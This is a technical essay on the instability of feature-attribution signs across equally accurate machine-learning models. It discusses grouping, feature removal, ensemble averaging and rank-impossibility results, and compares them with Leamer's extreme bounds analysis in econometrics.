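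The analyst has to add the correlated features' attributions within each model before finding the minimum and maximum. Adding the ends of the separate intervals gives [0.151, 1.449], which is more than four times the correct width, because no good model has both weights at their lowest or both at their highest. In a random forest, the analyst adds the features' attributions within each tree and then sorts the totals.

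Grouping helps only if the two features follow their usual pattern of rising and falling together. If the first feature is 1 and the second is −1, the sum of their attributions is the difference between the weights, which the data determine poorly. Its interval is [−0.832, 0.432], which contains zero, so the sign of the sum can still change. Such a case is very rare at a correlation of 0.9, but an applicant who asks for an explanation may be one of these unusual cases.

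Attributing predictions to groups of correlated features is an established idea. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) recommends that lenders treat strongly correlated predictors as one when explaining a refusal. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) points out that a group of many correlated features can matter a great deal even when none of them individually ranks among the top ten features.

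Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, apply the SHAP formula to whole groups, revealing all of a group's features at once. They prove that this gives the same result as adding up the attributions of the group's members if the groups are independent and the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group. Their proof is for the version of SHAP that infers unknown features from known ones. With the usual version, the model must still be such a sum, but the groups need not be independent. If features in different groups interact, the group's attribution can differ from the sum of its members' attributions, so an analyst should choose one of the two calculations and apply it to every good model.

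Grouping features makes the sign firmer but the explanation vaguer. In a car insurance example, Jullum and colleagues divide a model's features into personal information, track record and details of the car. Personal information raises the predicted chance of a claim for a single mother of four who drives 27 miles to work. The group includes her commute, income, gender and the number of her children who drive. From the total, she cannot tell which of these mattered or what to change, and an auditor cannot tell whether gender counted against her. Two large contributions of opposite sign could also cancel inside a group, even if each kept its sign across every good model.

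Jullum and colleagues write that there is "no gold standard for grouping features", and suggest grouping by meaning or by statistical dependence. This freedom is a weakness when the aim is to establish a sign, because an analyst could merge a disputed feature with a much stronger one and obtain consensus on the pair's sign, even if the two features are unrelated. Fixing the groups before computing the intervals prevents this.

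### Reversals in automatically fitted models

In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) studied how explanations vary among models that ordinary software produces. For each of 23 classification datasets, they trained a random forest with default settings as a baseline. They then ran auto-sklearn for one hour, a program that tries many combinations of data preparation, model type and settings, and had it optimize only for accuracy. Afterwards they computed each model's SHAP attributions for 100 test cases.

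In the cardiac disease data, height was one of the most important features in the baseline model. Sharma and colleagues fitted a straight line to each model's attributions for height, to see whether they rose or fell with height. In some models that were more accurate than the baseline, the line sloped downwards, so greater height tended to lower the predicted risk. In other models, including the baseline, the line sloped upwards or was flat. An analyst who reported only one of these models could therefore choose which direction to present as the finding.

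These models had to beat the random forest rather than come within a fixed tolerance of the best model, so they are not quite a Rashomon set, and some may be considerably less accurate than others. The slope also describes a trend over many people, so a reversed slope does not imply that every person's attribution changes sign. Still, nobody was searching for the reversals, and they appeared in models that many analysts would accept.

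Simulations by Sharma and colleagues suggest that redundancy causes sign changes, which the height result alone does not establish. In one simulation, two collinear features contained different amounts of noise. Attribution could shift between them without reducing accuracy, by an amount that depended on how much information the features shared. Another simulation compared a feature whose information was also present in other variables with one whose information was not. Only the redundant feature's contribution could change sign without reducing accuracy.

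Sharma and colleagues conclude that nobody can manipulate attributions without changing accuracy if all features are completely independent. Signs can still change if a tolerance allows some loss. In the two-feature example with no correlation, a feature with a fitted weight of 0.1 would have an interval of [−0.041, 0.241], so weak features can change sign even without redundancy. Redundancy makes strong features vulnerable to sign changes too.

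### Removing correlated features beforehand

A common response is to drop correlated features before fitting any model, as the house-price study in *Partial Order in Chaos* did. From 79 features, Laberge and colleagues kept only the numerical ones, and when two had a Spearman correlation above 0.55, they kept one of the two. They suspected that competing models would otherwise rely on different subsets of the correlated features. They also removed two features about dates, which left 15. The missing garage's contribution was still positive in some of the equally good models and negative in others.

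The two-feature example makes it possible to follow what such a step does to the interval. At a correlation of 0.9, an analyst can drop either feature, refit, and apply the same tolerance of 0.02 to the new best model:

| Features in the model | Rise in the lowest loss | Interval for the first | Interval for the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | [−0.024, 0.624] | [0.176, 0.824] |
| First only | 0.048 | [0.609, 0.891] | none |
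| Second only | 0.017 | none | [0.629, 0.911] |

An analyst who keeps only the first feature finds that it has a large positive contribution in every good model. One who keeps only the second finds the same for that feature, but learns nothing about the first. Both intervals are narrow, and neither shows the disagreement. The remaining feature's attribution is close to the pair's total of 0.8 because it now stands in for both features, so the analyst has in effect grouped them and named the group after one member.

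Dropping the second feature also raises the lowest loss by 0.048, more than twice the original tolerance. Every model used to compute the all-positive interval [0.609, 0.891] would therefore have failed the original threshold.

Statisticians have made similar objections. Gregorich and colleagues note that omitting a correlated variable removes the symptoms of correlation but changes how the model should be interpreted. As an alternative that keeps most of the predictive value, they list combining the correlated variables into a summary score. In *Dropping Highly Collinear Variables from a Model*, O'Brien argues that a variable should usually stay if removing it substantially changes the results for the variable of interest. The two digit-sharing numbers are an extreme case, since dropping either one would leave half of the outcome's variance unexplained.

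Removing correlated features can also change the rest of the explanation. *A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection* (2024) compared the most important features for detecting network attacks before and after omitting strongly correlated ones, and found that the retrained models could have top features inconsistent with the original set. The comparison covers importance, not signs, but it is further evidence that explaining a model retrained without correlated features is different from explaining the original model.

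Checking features in pairs can also miss the problem. A white blood cell count is the sum of the counts of five cell types. If those five counts were independent and equally variable, each would have a correlation of only 0.45 with the total, and all six features would pass a cut-off of 0.55. But any one of them is an exact function of the other five, so all six weights in a linear model could change without affecting its predictions. All six intervals would cover the whole number line. The variance inflation factor detects this dependence because it measures how well all the other features together predict a given feature.

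### Other reasons for a change of sign

Correlation between features is neither necessary nor sufficient for an attribution to change sign across equally good models. *Partial Order in Chaos* reports a simulation with five neural networks and four features. Two of the features had a correlation of 0.75, yet both had positive attributions in all five networks. The irrelevant feature's attribution changed sign between networks, although that feature was uncorrelated with the others.

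Sparse data can also cause sign changes. They probably explain the disagreement over the missing garage, and the simulated forests' predictions also differed most where there were few cases. Correlation can compound the problem, because SHAP then evaluates the model on some combinations of feature values that resemble nothing in the data, such as a tiny house with an enormous garage. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* warns that fitted models are unreliable on such combinations.

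Interactions can change a sign even when features are independent. Suppose two independent standardised features have fitted weights of 0.15 and 0.5, the tolerance is 0.02, and a case has the values 1 and −3. Among linear models, the first feature's interval is [0.009, 0.291], so it has sign consensus. If the models also include the product of the two features, with a fitted weight of zero, SHAP divides the product's contribution equally between the two features. For the first feature, *a* is then (1, 0, −1.5), with the last entry for the product. The half-width grows from 0.141 to 0.255, and the interval becomes [−0.105, 0.405]. Because this case has an extreme value of the second feature, a weak interaction that the data cannot rule out can reverse the sign.

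Evidence from real data is less direct. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* compared the rankings of attributions, not their signs, between models that predicted the same class for the same case. Across 93,510 comparisons on 24 datasets, the average rank correlation was 0.68 for two tree-based models but 0.42 for a tree-based model and a linear one. The paper explains this difference by the fact that trees can represent interactions and linear models cannot. The linear models were also less accurate, at 79 percent on average compared with about 82 percent for the trees, so a strict tolerance would exclude some of them.

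*GRANITE* (2026) examines disagreement between attribution methods applied to one model, and also traces it to interactions and dependence between features. It divides the cases into regions where these influences are weaker, and the methods agree better within each region. Whether the same division would narrow the range of a feature's contribution across good models is an open question.

Changing the baseline can also reverse signs, as in the earlier income example. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison in which changing the Integrated Gradients baseline from zero to the mean reversed the signs of most features' attributions in one model. Baseline choice cannot make a min-max interval cross zero, because the interval is computed with a fixed baseline. But two analysts who choose different baselines can each find sign consensus for the same feature, with opposite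 signs.

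## What a single averaged attribution leaves out

Analysts with several good models often average the models' attributions and report one number per feature. That number can't show whether the models agree on the feature's sign, because positive and negative attributions cancel. Still, the averaged model is often more accurate than the models it combines, and its explanations change less with retraining.

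Suppose five equally good credit models give one applicant these attributions for four features:

| Feature | Attributions in the five models | Average | Variance | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9, 1, 1, 1, 1.1 | 1 | 0.004 | [0.9, 1.1] |
| Q | −4, −2, 1, 4, 6 | 1 | 13.6 | [−4, 6] |
| R | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 3 | 1 | 1 | [0.5, 3] |
| S | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, −1 | 1 | 1 | [−1, 1.5] |

All four features have an average attribution of 1. Feature P raised the score by about 1 in every model, while feature Q raised it by 6 in one model and lowered it by 4 in another. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, separates P from Q. It doesn't separate R from S, although of the two only S changes sign. The attributions for S are those for R reflected around their average, which leaves both the average and the variance unchanged.

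### Five networks and an irrelevant feature

The five-network simulation in *Partial Order in Chaos* shows the problem in data that follow a known formula. Laberge and colleagues drew 1,000 cases with four standardised features. The first two have a correlation of 0.75, and the other two are independent of everything else. The outcome is:

$$y=-8\cos(x_1-x_2)\cos(x_1+x_2)+1.5\,x_3+\text{noise}$$

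The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The fourth feature is a dummy, meaning that it does not appear in the formula. The product of the two cosines equals half of cos(2*x*₁) + cos(2*x*₂), so without the noise the formula is also:

$$f(x)=-4\cos(2x_1)-4\cos(2x_2)+1.5\,x_3$$

The first two features therefore have identical curves, and swapping them changes nothing.

The researchers trained five neural networks independently. The networks' root-mean-square errors on test data ranged from 0.47 to 0.62, small compared with the outcome's standard deviation of 4.91, and the researchers saw no convincing reason to prefer one network. They explained the networks' predictions for a case in which every feature equals π/2. The formula gives 10.36 for this case, and the networks' predictions ranged from 9.05 to 10.05.

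Because the formula is additive, each feature's true SHAP attribution is the height of its curve minus the curve's average height. For the first feature, the height is −4cos(π) = 4 and the average over a standard normal distribution is −4*e*⁻², or about −0.54, so the attribution is 4.54. The same calculation for the other features gives the second column of this table, and the remaining columns describe the five networks:

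| Feature | True formula | Average attribution | Variance | Mean rank | Ordinal consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 4.54 | 3.90 | 0.34 | 2.2 | 0.87 |
| *x*₂ | 4.54 | 4.65 | 0.46 | 2.8 | 0.87 |
| *x*₃ | 2.36 | 2.23 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| *x*₄ | 0 | −0.15 | 0.12 | 0.0 | 1.00 |

The ranks run from 0 for the attribution with the smallest absolute value to 3 for the largest. Ordinal consensus measures how closely the networks' ranks agree, where 1 means perfect agreement.

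The fourth feature has no effect, and its attribution has different signs in different networks. An analyst with only the averages might report that it slightly lowered the prediction. The first and second features are symmetric by construction and have the same value in this case, but the analyst might also report that the second contributed more. The second does contribute more in four of the networks, but the first contributes more in the fifth. That network has an error of 0.512, the second lowest of the five, so its accuracy is no reason to ignore it.

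Laberge and colleagues instead keep only the statements that hold in all five networks. The first three features raised the prediction, and the first and second each contributed more than the third. They don't rank the first two against each other, and they drop the fourth. These statements are all true of the formula. But five networks are a small sample of the good ones, so the statements might not hold in a sixth.

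### Why the uncertainty scores do not settle the sign

The scores in the table come from two earlier methods. In *Effects of Uncertainty on the Quality of Feature Importance Explanations*, Shaikhina, Bhatt and colleagues average a feature's attributions over many candidate models and report the variance as a measure of uncertainty. They can weight the models equally or by accuracy on held-out data. They prove that, with equal weights, the average attribution equals the SHAP attribution of the averaged model. In their tests with ensembles of 10 to 100 neural networks, the two calculations matched to five decimal places.

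A case from car insurance motivates the method. A data scientist called Grace had several models that predicted claims accurately. In some of them, past accidents lowered the predicted chance of a claim for certain drivers. Grace found this implausible, discarded the models that used driving history, and deployed one that did not. The deployed model rated more new customers as low risk, and Grace retired it early, fearing commercial damage. Averaging over all the candidate models avoids choosing one because its explanation looks sensible.

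The other method averages ranks instead of attributions. Schulz, Poyiadzi and Santos-Rodriguez (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Explanations*, explain an image classifier by fitting many LIME models to random variations of one image. Each LIME model gives every region of the image a coefficient, and they rank the regions by coefficient and average the ranks. Ordinal consensus is close to 1 when the rankings agree, about 0.5 when a region's ranks are spread evenly, and close to 0 when they split between the two extremes. (The appendix of *Partial Order in Chaos* swaps the names of the two methods' inventors.)

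A feature can have perfect ordinal consensus even when models disagree about its sign. The dummy feature scores 1.00 because every network ranks it last. The first two features score 0.87 because a single network reverses their order. The usual calculation finds the share of models on each side of every boundary between neighbouring ranks and takes the smaller one. For the second feature, these smaller shares are 0, 0 and 0.2, so the score is 1 − 2 × 0.2/3, or 0.87. The calculation uses only ranks, so an attribution can change sign without affecting the score.

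Schulz and colleagues rank signed coefficients, while the five-network comparison ranks absolute sizes. Keeping the signs doesn't solve the problem, because ranks can agree perfectly even when a contribution changes sign, as the address's does across the three models in the loan example.

Variance is more informative when combined with the average. Suppose *M* models have an average attribution of μ and a variance of *V*, and one model's attribution is a distance *d* below the average. The other *M* − 1 attributions must then lie above the average by *d* in total. Their squared distances add up to at least *d*²/(*M* − 1), so:

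$$MV\ \ge\ d^2+\frac{d^2}{M-1},\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad d\ \le\ \sqrt{(M-1)V}$$

The same limit applies to an attribution above the average. If this limit is smaller than the absolute value of μ, all *M* models must agree on the sign. For the third feature in the simulation, the limit is √(4 × 0.10) = 0.63, less than the average of 2.23, which is enough to show that all five networks give it a positive attribution.

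A large variance can also prove that the networks disagree about the sign. The five attributions for the dummy average −0.15. If none were positive, their variance could be at most 0.09, which occurs when one is −0.75 and the others are zero. The actual variance is 0.12, so at least one network must give the dummy a positive attribution.

Between these two limits, the variance doesn't determine whether the models agree, as features R and S show. This undecided range widens as the number of models grows. With 100 models, the average must be almost ten times the standard deviation to guarantee agreement, and few features meet that condition.

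Both calculations also cover only the models the analyst trained. Shaikhina and colleagues found that their variance estimates hardly improved beyond about 60 models. The lowest and highest attributions are harder to estimate, because one unusual model can extend the range while barely changing the variance.

The variance is still useful as a warning. Shaikhina and colleagues compared ordinary cases in census data with cases whose predictions were unusually uncertain. The average variance of the exact SHAP attributions was more than five times as high for the uncertain cases. An analyst could use the variance to decide which cases most need a min-max interval.

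### What the sign of an average implies

If a feature's attribution is positive in every good model, any average over those models is positive too. But a positive or negative average doesn't show that all the models agree on the sign. Feature S has a positive average although its attribution is negative in one model. In the census forests, self-employment had a negative average although its attribution was positive in some good forests.

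If a feature's average attribution is negative, at least one good model must give it a negative attribution, so the feature did not raise the prediction in every good model. The average doesn't show whether all the good models give it a negative attribution or only some do.

*Partial Order in Chaos* proves a similar one-way result for rankings. If one feature ranks below another in the partial order, it never ranks above it when an analyst averages the models or the ranks, provided that all the averaged models belong to the Rashomon set. For ranks, this follows because the lower feature's rank is no higher than the other's in each model, so its average rank is no higher either. Laberge and colleagues consider this consistency with averaging important because attributions, unlike predictions, have no true values in real data for testing competing methods. The partial order does, however, leave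 out pairs on which good models disagree.

Averaging attributions can reverse a ranking by absolute size that holds in every model, but only when the models lack sign consensus on a feature. Suppose feature A has attributions of +3 and −3 in two models, and feature B has +1 in both. A ranks above B in each model, but A's average is 0 and B's is 1, so averaging ranks B above A. The partial order avoids this because it does not rank features without sign consensus.

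### The case for the averaged model

With squared loss, averaging predictions is never worse than using a typical member of the group. Write *f̄* for the average of *M* models. For any case with true value *y*, expanding the squares gives:

$$(\bar f-y)^2=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}(f_k-y)^2-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}(f_k-\bar f)^2$$

The first term on the right is the models' average squared error, and the second measures how much their predictions differ. The averaged model's squared error is lower than the models' average by exactly the second term, but it can still be higher than the best model's. For example, if the true value is 0 and two models predict 0 and 2, the averaged model predicts 1. Its squared error is 1, which is lower than the models' average of 2 but higher than the first model's 0.

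In the simulation, the averaged network beat every member, with a root-mean-square error of 0.42 against 0.47 for the best of the five. This is also an objection to treating the five networks as equally good. The best single network's mean squared error is about 0.221, which is 25 percent higher than the averaged network's 0.176. If the model class included averages of networks and the tolerance were 10 percent, none of the five would be in the Rashomon set, and the difference in sign between their attributions to the dummy would no longer count. But averages of other networks might still qualify, and their attributions to the dummy could also differ in sign.

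When the averaged model makes the decisions, its attribution is the right explanation of them. If the bank in the loan example scores applicants with the average of models A, B and C, then years at current address raised this applicant's score by 0.7 points relative to the baseline.

The average is misleading when the bank uses only one of the models. If it used model C, the address lowered the applicant's score by 1 point, so an explanation based on the average would give the wrong sign.

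The average also depends on how often each kind of model appears. If the bank trained three more models with the same attributions as C, the average for the address would fall from +0.7 to −0.2. The min-max interval would remain [−1, +2], because repeating an attribution doesn't change the lowest or highest value. The interval therefore doesn't depend on how often a training program produces each model, though this doesn't settle whether a large majority of models should count for more than one model that disagrees with it.

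### Why larger ensembles agree with one another

Averaging also makes explanations easier to reproduce. In *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) trained 1,000 neural networks on each of five financial datasets, changing only the random starting weights. They combined the networks into ensembles of up to 20 and compared the explanations of ensembles that shared no networks.

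One measure is the chance that a person's five most important features stay the same, with the same signs, when one ensemble replaces another. For Give Me Some Credit, a loan-default dataset, the median chance rose from 50 percent to 95 percent as the ensembles grew. Test accuracy also improved.

Some datasets needed many networks. For home equity loans, the chance was about zero with single networks and reached about 40 percent only with ensembles of 12. Ley and colleagues developed two ways to get more variety from each trained network. One adds random noise to a network's weights and averages the resulting variants. The other finds a path of nearly constant loss between two trained networks and samples more networks from it. They combined the two methods and reached the same 40 percent with only two trained networks.

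They also checked whether two explanations agreed on the sign of every feature. This table gives the average share of cases in which they did, using a version of SHAP for neural networks:

| Dataset | Features | Single networks | Plain averages of four | Four networks with both techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 6 | 51% | 66% | 78% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 39% | 58% | 66% |
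| Home equity loans | 23 | 2% | 9% | 14% |
| German credit | 70 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Credit card default | 90 | 0% | 2% | 3% |

Averaging four networks often leaves the sign of at least one feature's contribution uncertain. Requiring every sign to hold is a strict test for datasets with many features, because one contribution close to zero is enough to fail it. When Ley and colleagues looked only at the five most important features, those that appeared in both explanations usually kept their signs.

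Two ensembles can agree on the sign of a feature's attribution even when the networks inside them often disagree. Suppose the attributions of individually trained networks follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1. About 58 percent of the networks then give the feature a positive attribution, so two networks agree on the sign only about 51 percent of the time. The average attribution of 100 networks has the same mean but a standard deviation of only 0.1. It is positive about 98 percent of the time, and two such averages agree on the sign about 96 percent of the time.

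Getting the same sign after retraining a large ensemble is good evidence about the mean attribution that the training procedure produces. It is not evidence that the data rule out the opposite sign, because four in ten good networks in this example would have given the opposite sign.

### An impossibility theorem about rankings

The most ambitious case for averaging comes from *The Attribution Impossibility*, in which Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when good models rank two features in opposite orders. A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the first is more important in the model. It is stable if it is the same for every model, and complete if it orders every pair of features.

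The proof is short. Suppose feature *j* is more important than feature *k* in one model and less important in another. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say *j*, and a stable ranking must keep that order for both models. But a ranking faithful to the second model must put *k* first, which is a contradiction. Caraker and colleagues also show that standard training methods unavoidably produce opposite orders when two correlated features play interchangeable roles in the data.

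A survey of 77 public datasets measured how common the problem is. For each dataset, 20 gradient-boosted models were trained, differing only in the seed, and compared on pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5 in absolute value. A dataset counted as unstable if, for at least one such pair, more than 10 percent of the models ranked the two features in the opposite order from the majority. By this standard, 52 of the datasets, or 68 percent, were unstable.

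The rate was 35 percent for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93 percent for the rest. Part of this difference may come from the definition, since a dataset counts if it has even one unstable pair, and datasets with more features have more pairs. Caraker and colleagues consider 68 percent a conservative figure because 20 models are often too few to detect instability near the threshold. They also caution that most of the datasets come from a benchmark collection, which may not represent the data that companies use. In a check on eight of the datasets, different training settings gave rates from 50 to 75 percent.

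Their remedy, DASH, gives up completeness. It trains many models, averages each feature's importance over them, and reports a tie when the averages are too close to separate. On simulated data, single models reversed the order of correlated features in 16 to 19 percent of comparisons, and averages over 25 models did so in 3 to 4 percent. Some pairs need more models. In a breast cancer dataset, measurements of cell nucleus perimeter and area had a correlation of 0.98, and their reversal rate was 48 percent with single models, 30 percent with averages of 25, and zero with averages of 50.

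DASH doesn't change the deployed model, so its ranking describes what the training procedure tends to produce, not why that model reached a particular decision. When users need to understand the deployed model, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting its own attributions alongside the average, with a warning about instability.

Neither the theorem nor the remedy deals with signs, because the importance scores are never negative. For SHAP, they are the average absolute value of a feature's attributions over a dataset, so attributions of +2 and −2 both count as 2. If the applicant in the opening example represented the whole dataset, feature Q would have an average importance of 3.4, the highest of the four. DASH could rank it first without showing that it lowered the score in two of the five models.

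A feature can also keep its sign across models while its rank changes, or the reverse. Both happen in the simulation with five networks, where the first two features swap ranks but always have positive attributions, and the dummy feature always ranks last but changes sign. So every strong feature may keep its sign in a dataset from the 68 percent with unstable ranks, while some features may change sign across models in a dataset from the 32 percent with stable ranks.

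## Whether one dissenting model is enough

A min-max interval shows a direction only if the feature's attribution has the same sign in every good model. If the attribution is positive in 999 good models and negative in one, the interval crosses zero and the analyst reports no direction. The analyst could instead report the share of models on each side of zero, but that share depends on how the analyst counts the models. Economists had a similar dispute in the 1980s and 1990s about the signs of regression coefficients.

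*Partial Order in Chaos* concedes that its method may seem unnecessarily strict when it reports nothing because one model in 1,000 disagrees with the rest. The paper defends requiring unanimity with a technical argument about rankings and a philosophical one about what a good model is.

### Circular rankings under majority rule

A ranking of features should be transitive: if income outranks savings and savings outrank age, then income should outrank age. Unanimity guarantees this, because a chain that holds in every model also holds for the whole set. Majority rule does not. Suppose three good models give these attributions:

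| Feature | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Savings | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Age | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Income outranks savings in models 1 and 3, savings outrank age in models 1 and 2, and age outranks income in models 2 and 3. Each comparison has a two-thirds majority, but the three are circular, so they can't be combined into a consistent ranking.

A stricter majority makes circles harder to produce. No single model can rank features in a circle, so every model must reject at least one of the *k* comparisons in a circle of *k* features. If each comparison has the support of a share τ of the models, at most a share *k*(1 − τ) can reject any of them. A circle is therefore possible only if:

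$$\tau\le 1-\frac{1}{k}$$

A 90 percent rule can produce a circle of ten features, but a circle under a 99.9 percent rule requires at least 1,000 features. The house-price study has 15 features, so any rule above 93.3 percent excludes circles there.

Transitivity can fail even without a circle. Under a 95 percent rule, income might outrank savings in 95 percent of the models and savings might outrank age in 95 percent, while income outranks age in only 90 percent. The analyst would then report the first two rankings but not the third. Laberge and colleagues note that further processing can restore transitivity but makes it hard to explain why a particular ranking is present or absent. Under unanimity, a missing ranking between two features with sign consensus simply means that two good models disagree about their order.

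This argument supports requiring unanimity for rankings but not for signs. A statement about a sign concerns only one feature, so such statements don't form chains. Majority signs can still conflict with the overall prediction, because each model's attributions add up to its prediction minus the baseline. Suppose three models give three features the attributions (+1, +1, −3), (+1, −3, +1) and (−3, +1, +1). By majority, each feature raised the prediction, but all three models predict 1 below the baseline.

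That clash can't occur in the 999-to-1 case unless there are at least 1,000 features. With 12 features and one dissenting model for each, at most 12 of the 1,000 models differ from the majority sign on at least one feature. At least 988 models match the majority sign on every feature, so the majority signs are consistent with one another.

### Whether the existence of a good model settles the matter

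Laberge and colleagues argue on philosophical grounds that one dissenting model is enough to call into question the claim supported by the other 999, because that model meets the threshold for satisfactory performance. They add that if it performs worse than the rest, a slightly lower tolerance will remove it.

One dissenting model is enough to refute a claim about every good model, such as the bank's claim about the settled address. But a weaker claim, such as "most of the good models we trained give the address a positive attribution", can still be true despite one counterexample, and it may be all a reader needs.

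The defence also makes loss the only test of a good model, although analysts often know more than the data show. In *Let's Take the Con Out of Econometrics*, Leamer (1983) prefers a smooth curve for the effect of fertilizer on crop yield to a meandering one that fits the data better, because yield probably rises smoothly to a single peak. An analyst with such knowledge can build it into the model class, for instance by allowing only smooth curves. Doing this before computing the interval avoids discarding a dissenting model after seeing its sign, which would let the analyst choose the answer.

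In the random-forest method, dissenting models can be far rarer than one in 1,000. Suppose the attributions of 1,000 trees follow a bell curve with a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, and a forest must contain at least 798 of those trees, as in the census study. The interval is about [−0.45, +0.25]. An analyst gets the upper end by leaving out the 202 trees with the lowest attributions. But almost all the forests that meet the minimum have attributions close to −0.1, and fewer than one in a billion has a positive attribution.

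Those positive forests are accurate, but someone would have to assemble them on purpose. They matter if a company might search for a model with a convenient explanation, and requiring unanimity protects against that. They matter very little for predicting what will happen when the company retrains its model in the ordinary way.

### Extreme bounds analysis

Leamer worried about economists who fit many models, perhaps thousands, and publish the ones they like. For example, a regression of US murder rates in 1950 on 12 variables implied that each execution deterred 13 murders, but another economist might have chosen different variables. Leamer wanted researchers to report the range of conclusions that a whole set of assumptions produces. If the conclusions differed radically, Leamer would suspend judgement or try to narrow the set. In Leamer's view, an inference is not believable "if it can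 be reversed by minor changes in assumptions".

Extreme bounds analysis, which Leamer developed in articles from 1983 and 1985, applies this idea to regression coefficients. The analyst includes some variables in every regression, treats others as doubtful, and finds the lowest and highest values of a coefficient as the doubtful variables change. The coefficient is fragile if this range includes zero. Hlavac (2016), who describes software for the method in *ExtremeBounds*, points out that a single regression is enough to make a coefficient fragile.

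Leamer sometimes accepted less than unanimity. Economists usually assume that regression errors follow a normal distribution. If sensible alternatives gave the same inference 99 times out of 100, Leamer wrote, economists could adopt normality as a convention and worry about more important things.

In 1992 Ross Levine and David Renelt used extreme bounds to study why some countries' economies grow faster than others. They widened the range of estimates by two standard errors at each end to allow for sampling error. Almost all the relationships they tested were fragile, but the link between growth and the share of national income spent on investment was robust. Some readers concluded that economists could learn nothing from growth regressions.

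### Four million regressions

Sala-i-Martin (1997), in *I Just Ran Four Million Regressions*, argued that the test was at fault because almost any variable will fail it if a researcher runs enough regressions. If a coefficient's estimates can fall on both sides of zero, one of those regressions will eventually give the opposite sign.

Sala-i-Martin tested 59 variables that other economists had linked to growth. Every regression included a country's income, life expectancy and primary school enrolment in 1960, along with the variable under test and three of the remaining 58, which gave 30,856 regressions per variable. Only the Confucian share of the population passed the extreme bounds test, and that variable mainly identifies the fast-growing economies of East Asia.

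The alternative rule uses all the regressions. Each one gives an estimate and a standard error, which define a bell curve for the coefficient. Sala-i-Martin calculated the share of the area under each curve that lay on either side of zero, then averaged these shares, giving more weight to regressions with a higher likelihood, a measure of how well they fit the data. A variable passed if more than 95 percent of the averaged area lay on one side, and 21 of the 59 variables did.

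Five variables show how differently the two rules can judge the same results:

| Variable | Extreme bounds | Regressions in which it was significant | Share on one side of zero, weighted by fit | Share with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confucian share of population | [0.0038, 0.1266] | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Income in 1960 | [−0.0336, 0.0009] | 99.98% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Equipment investment | [−0.0396, 0.5268] | 99.97% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
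| Revolutions and coups | [−0.0377, 0.0358] | 2.81% | 0.995 | 0.696 |
| Land area | [−0.0031, 0.0043] | 0.02% | 0.532 | 0.539 |

Income in 1960, which Sala-i-Martin tested separately, was significant in all but seven of 32,509 regressions, yet it counts as fragile. Unlike the exception in the 999-to-1 case, these seven probably had the same sign as the rest. The upper bound of 0.0009 includes two standard errors, so a positive estimate would need a standard error below 0.00045, about a fifth of the typical value of 0.0023. A min-max interval does not add standard errors, so it would probably have shown sign consensus for income across these regressions.

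The variable for revolutions and coups illustrates a weakness of the weighted share. It was significant in fewer than 3 percent of the regressions, but its weighted share is 0.995. Sala-i-Martin explains that one or a few regressions can fit so much better than the rest that they receive all the weight. Their good fit may also be misleading, for instance if a variable is partly a result of growth rather than a cause.

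With equal weights, six of the 21 successful variables fall to 0.95 or below and one other rises above 0.95, so 16 pass. Sala-i-Martin's text mentions only four of the six, but the results table includes them all. Sturm and de Haan (2000), in *No Need to Run Millions of Regressions*, prefer equal weights because a high likelihood may not mean that a model is probably true. They also found that the results depended heavily on a few unusual countries. Removing these countries raised the number of variables significant in more than 95 percent of regressions from three to 13.

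### Regressions that fit badly

Other critics objected to the choice of regressions. *What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?* (1985) argued that extreme bounds were arbitrary in the same way as the selective reporting Leamer wanted to replace. The investment rate, for example, passed Levine and Renelt's test but failed the same test in Sala-i-Martin's larger set of regressions, even though it was significant in 97 percent of them.

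Ericsson's 2008 Federal Reserve discussion paper, *The Fragility of Sensitivity Analysis*, shows that a coefficient can be fragile even when the correct regression estimates it precisely. In one example, two variables have a correlation of 0.5 and true coefficients of 1 and −3. With 100 observations, a regression with both variables estimates the first coefficient as about 1, with a standard error of only 0.12. Leaving out the second variable changes the estimate to 1 + 0.5 × (−3) = −0.5, so the extreme bounds run from −0.5 to 1 and the coefficient counts as fragile.

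The dissenting regression in this example has a mean squared error of 7.75, compared with 1 for the correct model, so no reasonable tolerance would include it in a Rashomon set. With a tolerance of 5 percent, the min-max interval for the first coefficient is about [0.74, 1.26]. The interval would reach zero only at a tolerance of 75 percent.

Ericsson describes variants of extreme bounds analysis that have a similar safeguard. Leamer and Herman Leonard proposed one in 1983 that considers only coefficients inside an ellipsoid of high likelihood around the best estimate. For linear regression, the Rashomon set is also an ellipsoid. Sala-i-Martin's objection has less force against such variants, because running more regressions can't produce a counterexample if the coefficient has the same sign in every model in the ellipsoid.

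The safeguard does not help when all the models lack the same important variable, as the models that imitate COMPAS may. Ericsson concludes that neither a robust result nor a fragile one shows whether the true model is among those considered.

Leamer later proposed a more gradual measure than the labels "robust" and "fragile". The s-value, short for "sturdy", is the midpoint of a range of estimates divided by half the range's width. It is above 1 or below −1 when the range excludes zero. For the bounds in the table, the s-value is 1.06 for the Confucian share, −0.95 for income in 1960 and −0.03 for revolutions and coups. Income and revolutions and coups are both fragile under extreme bounds analysis, but income narrowly misses being robust.

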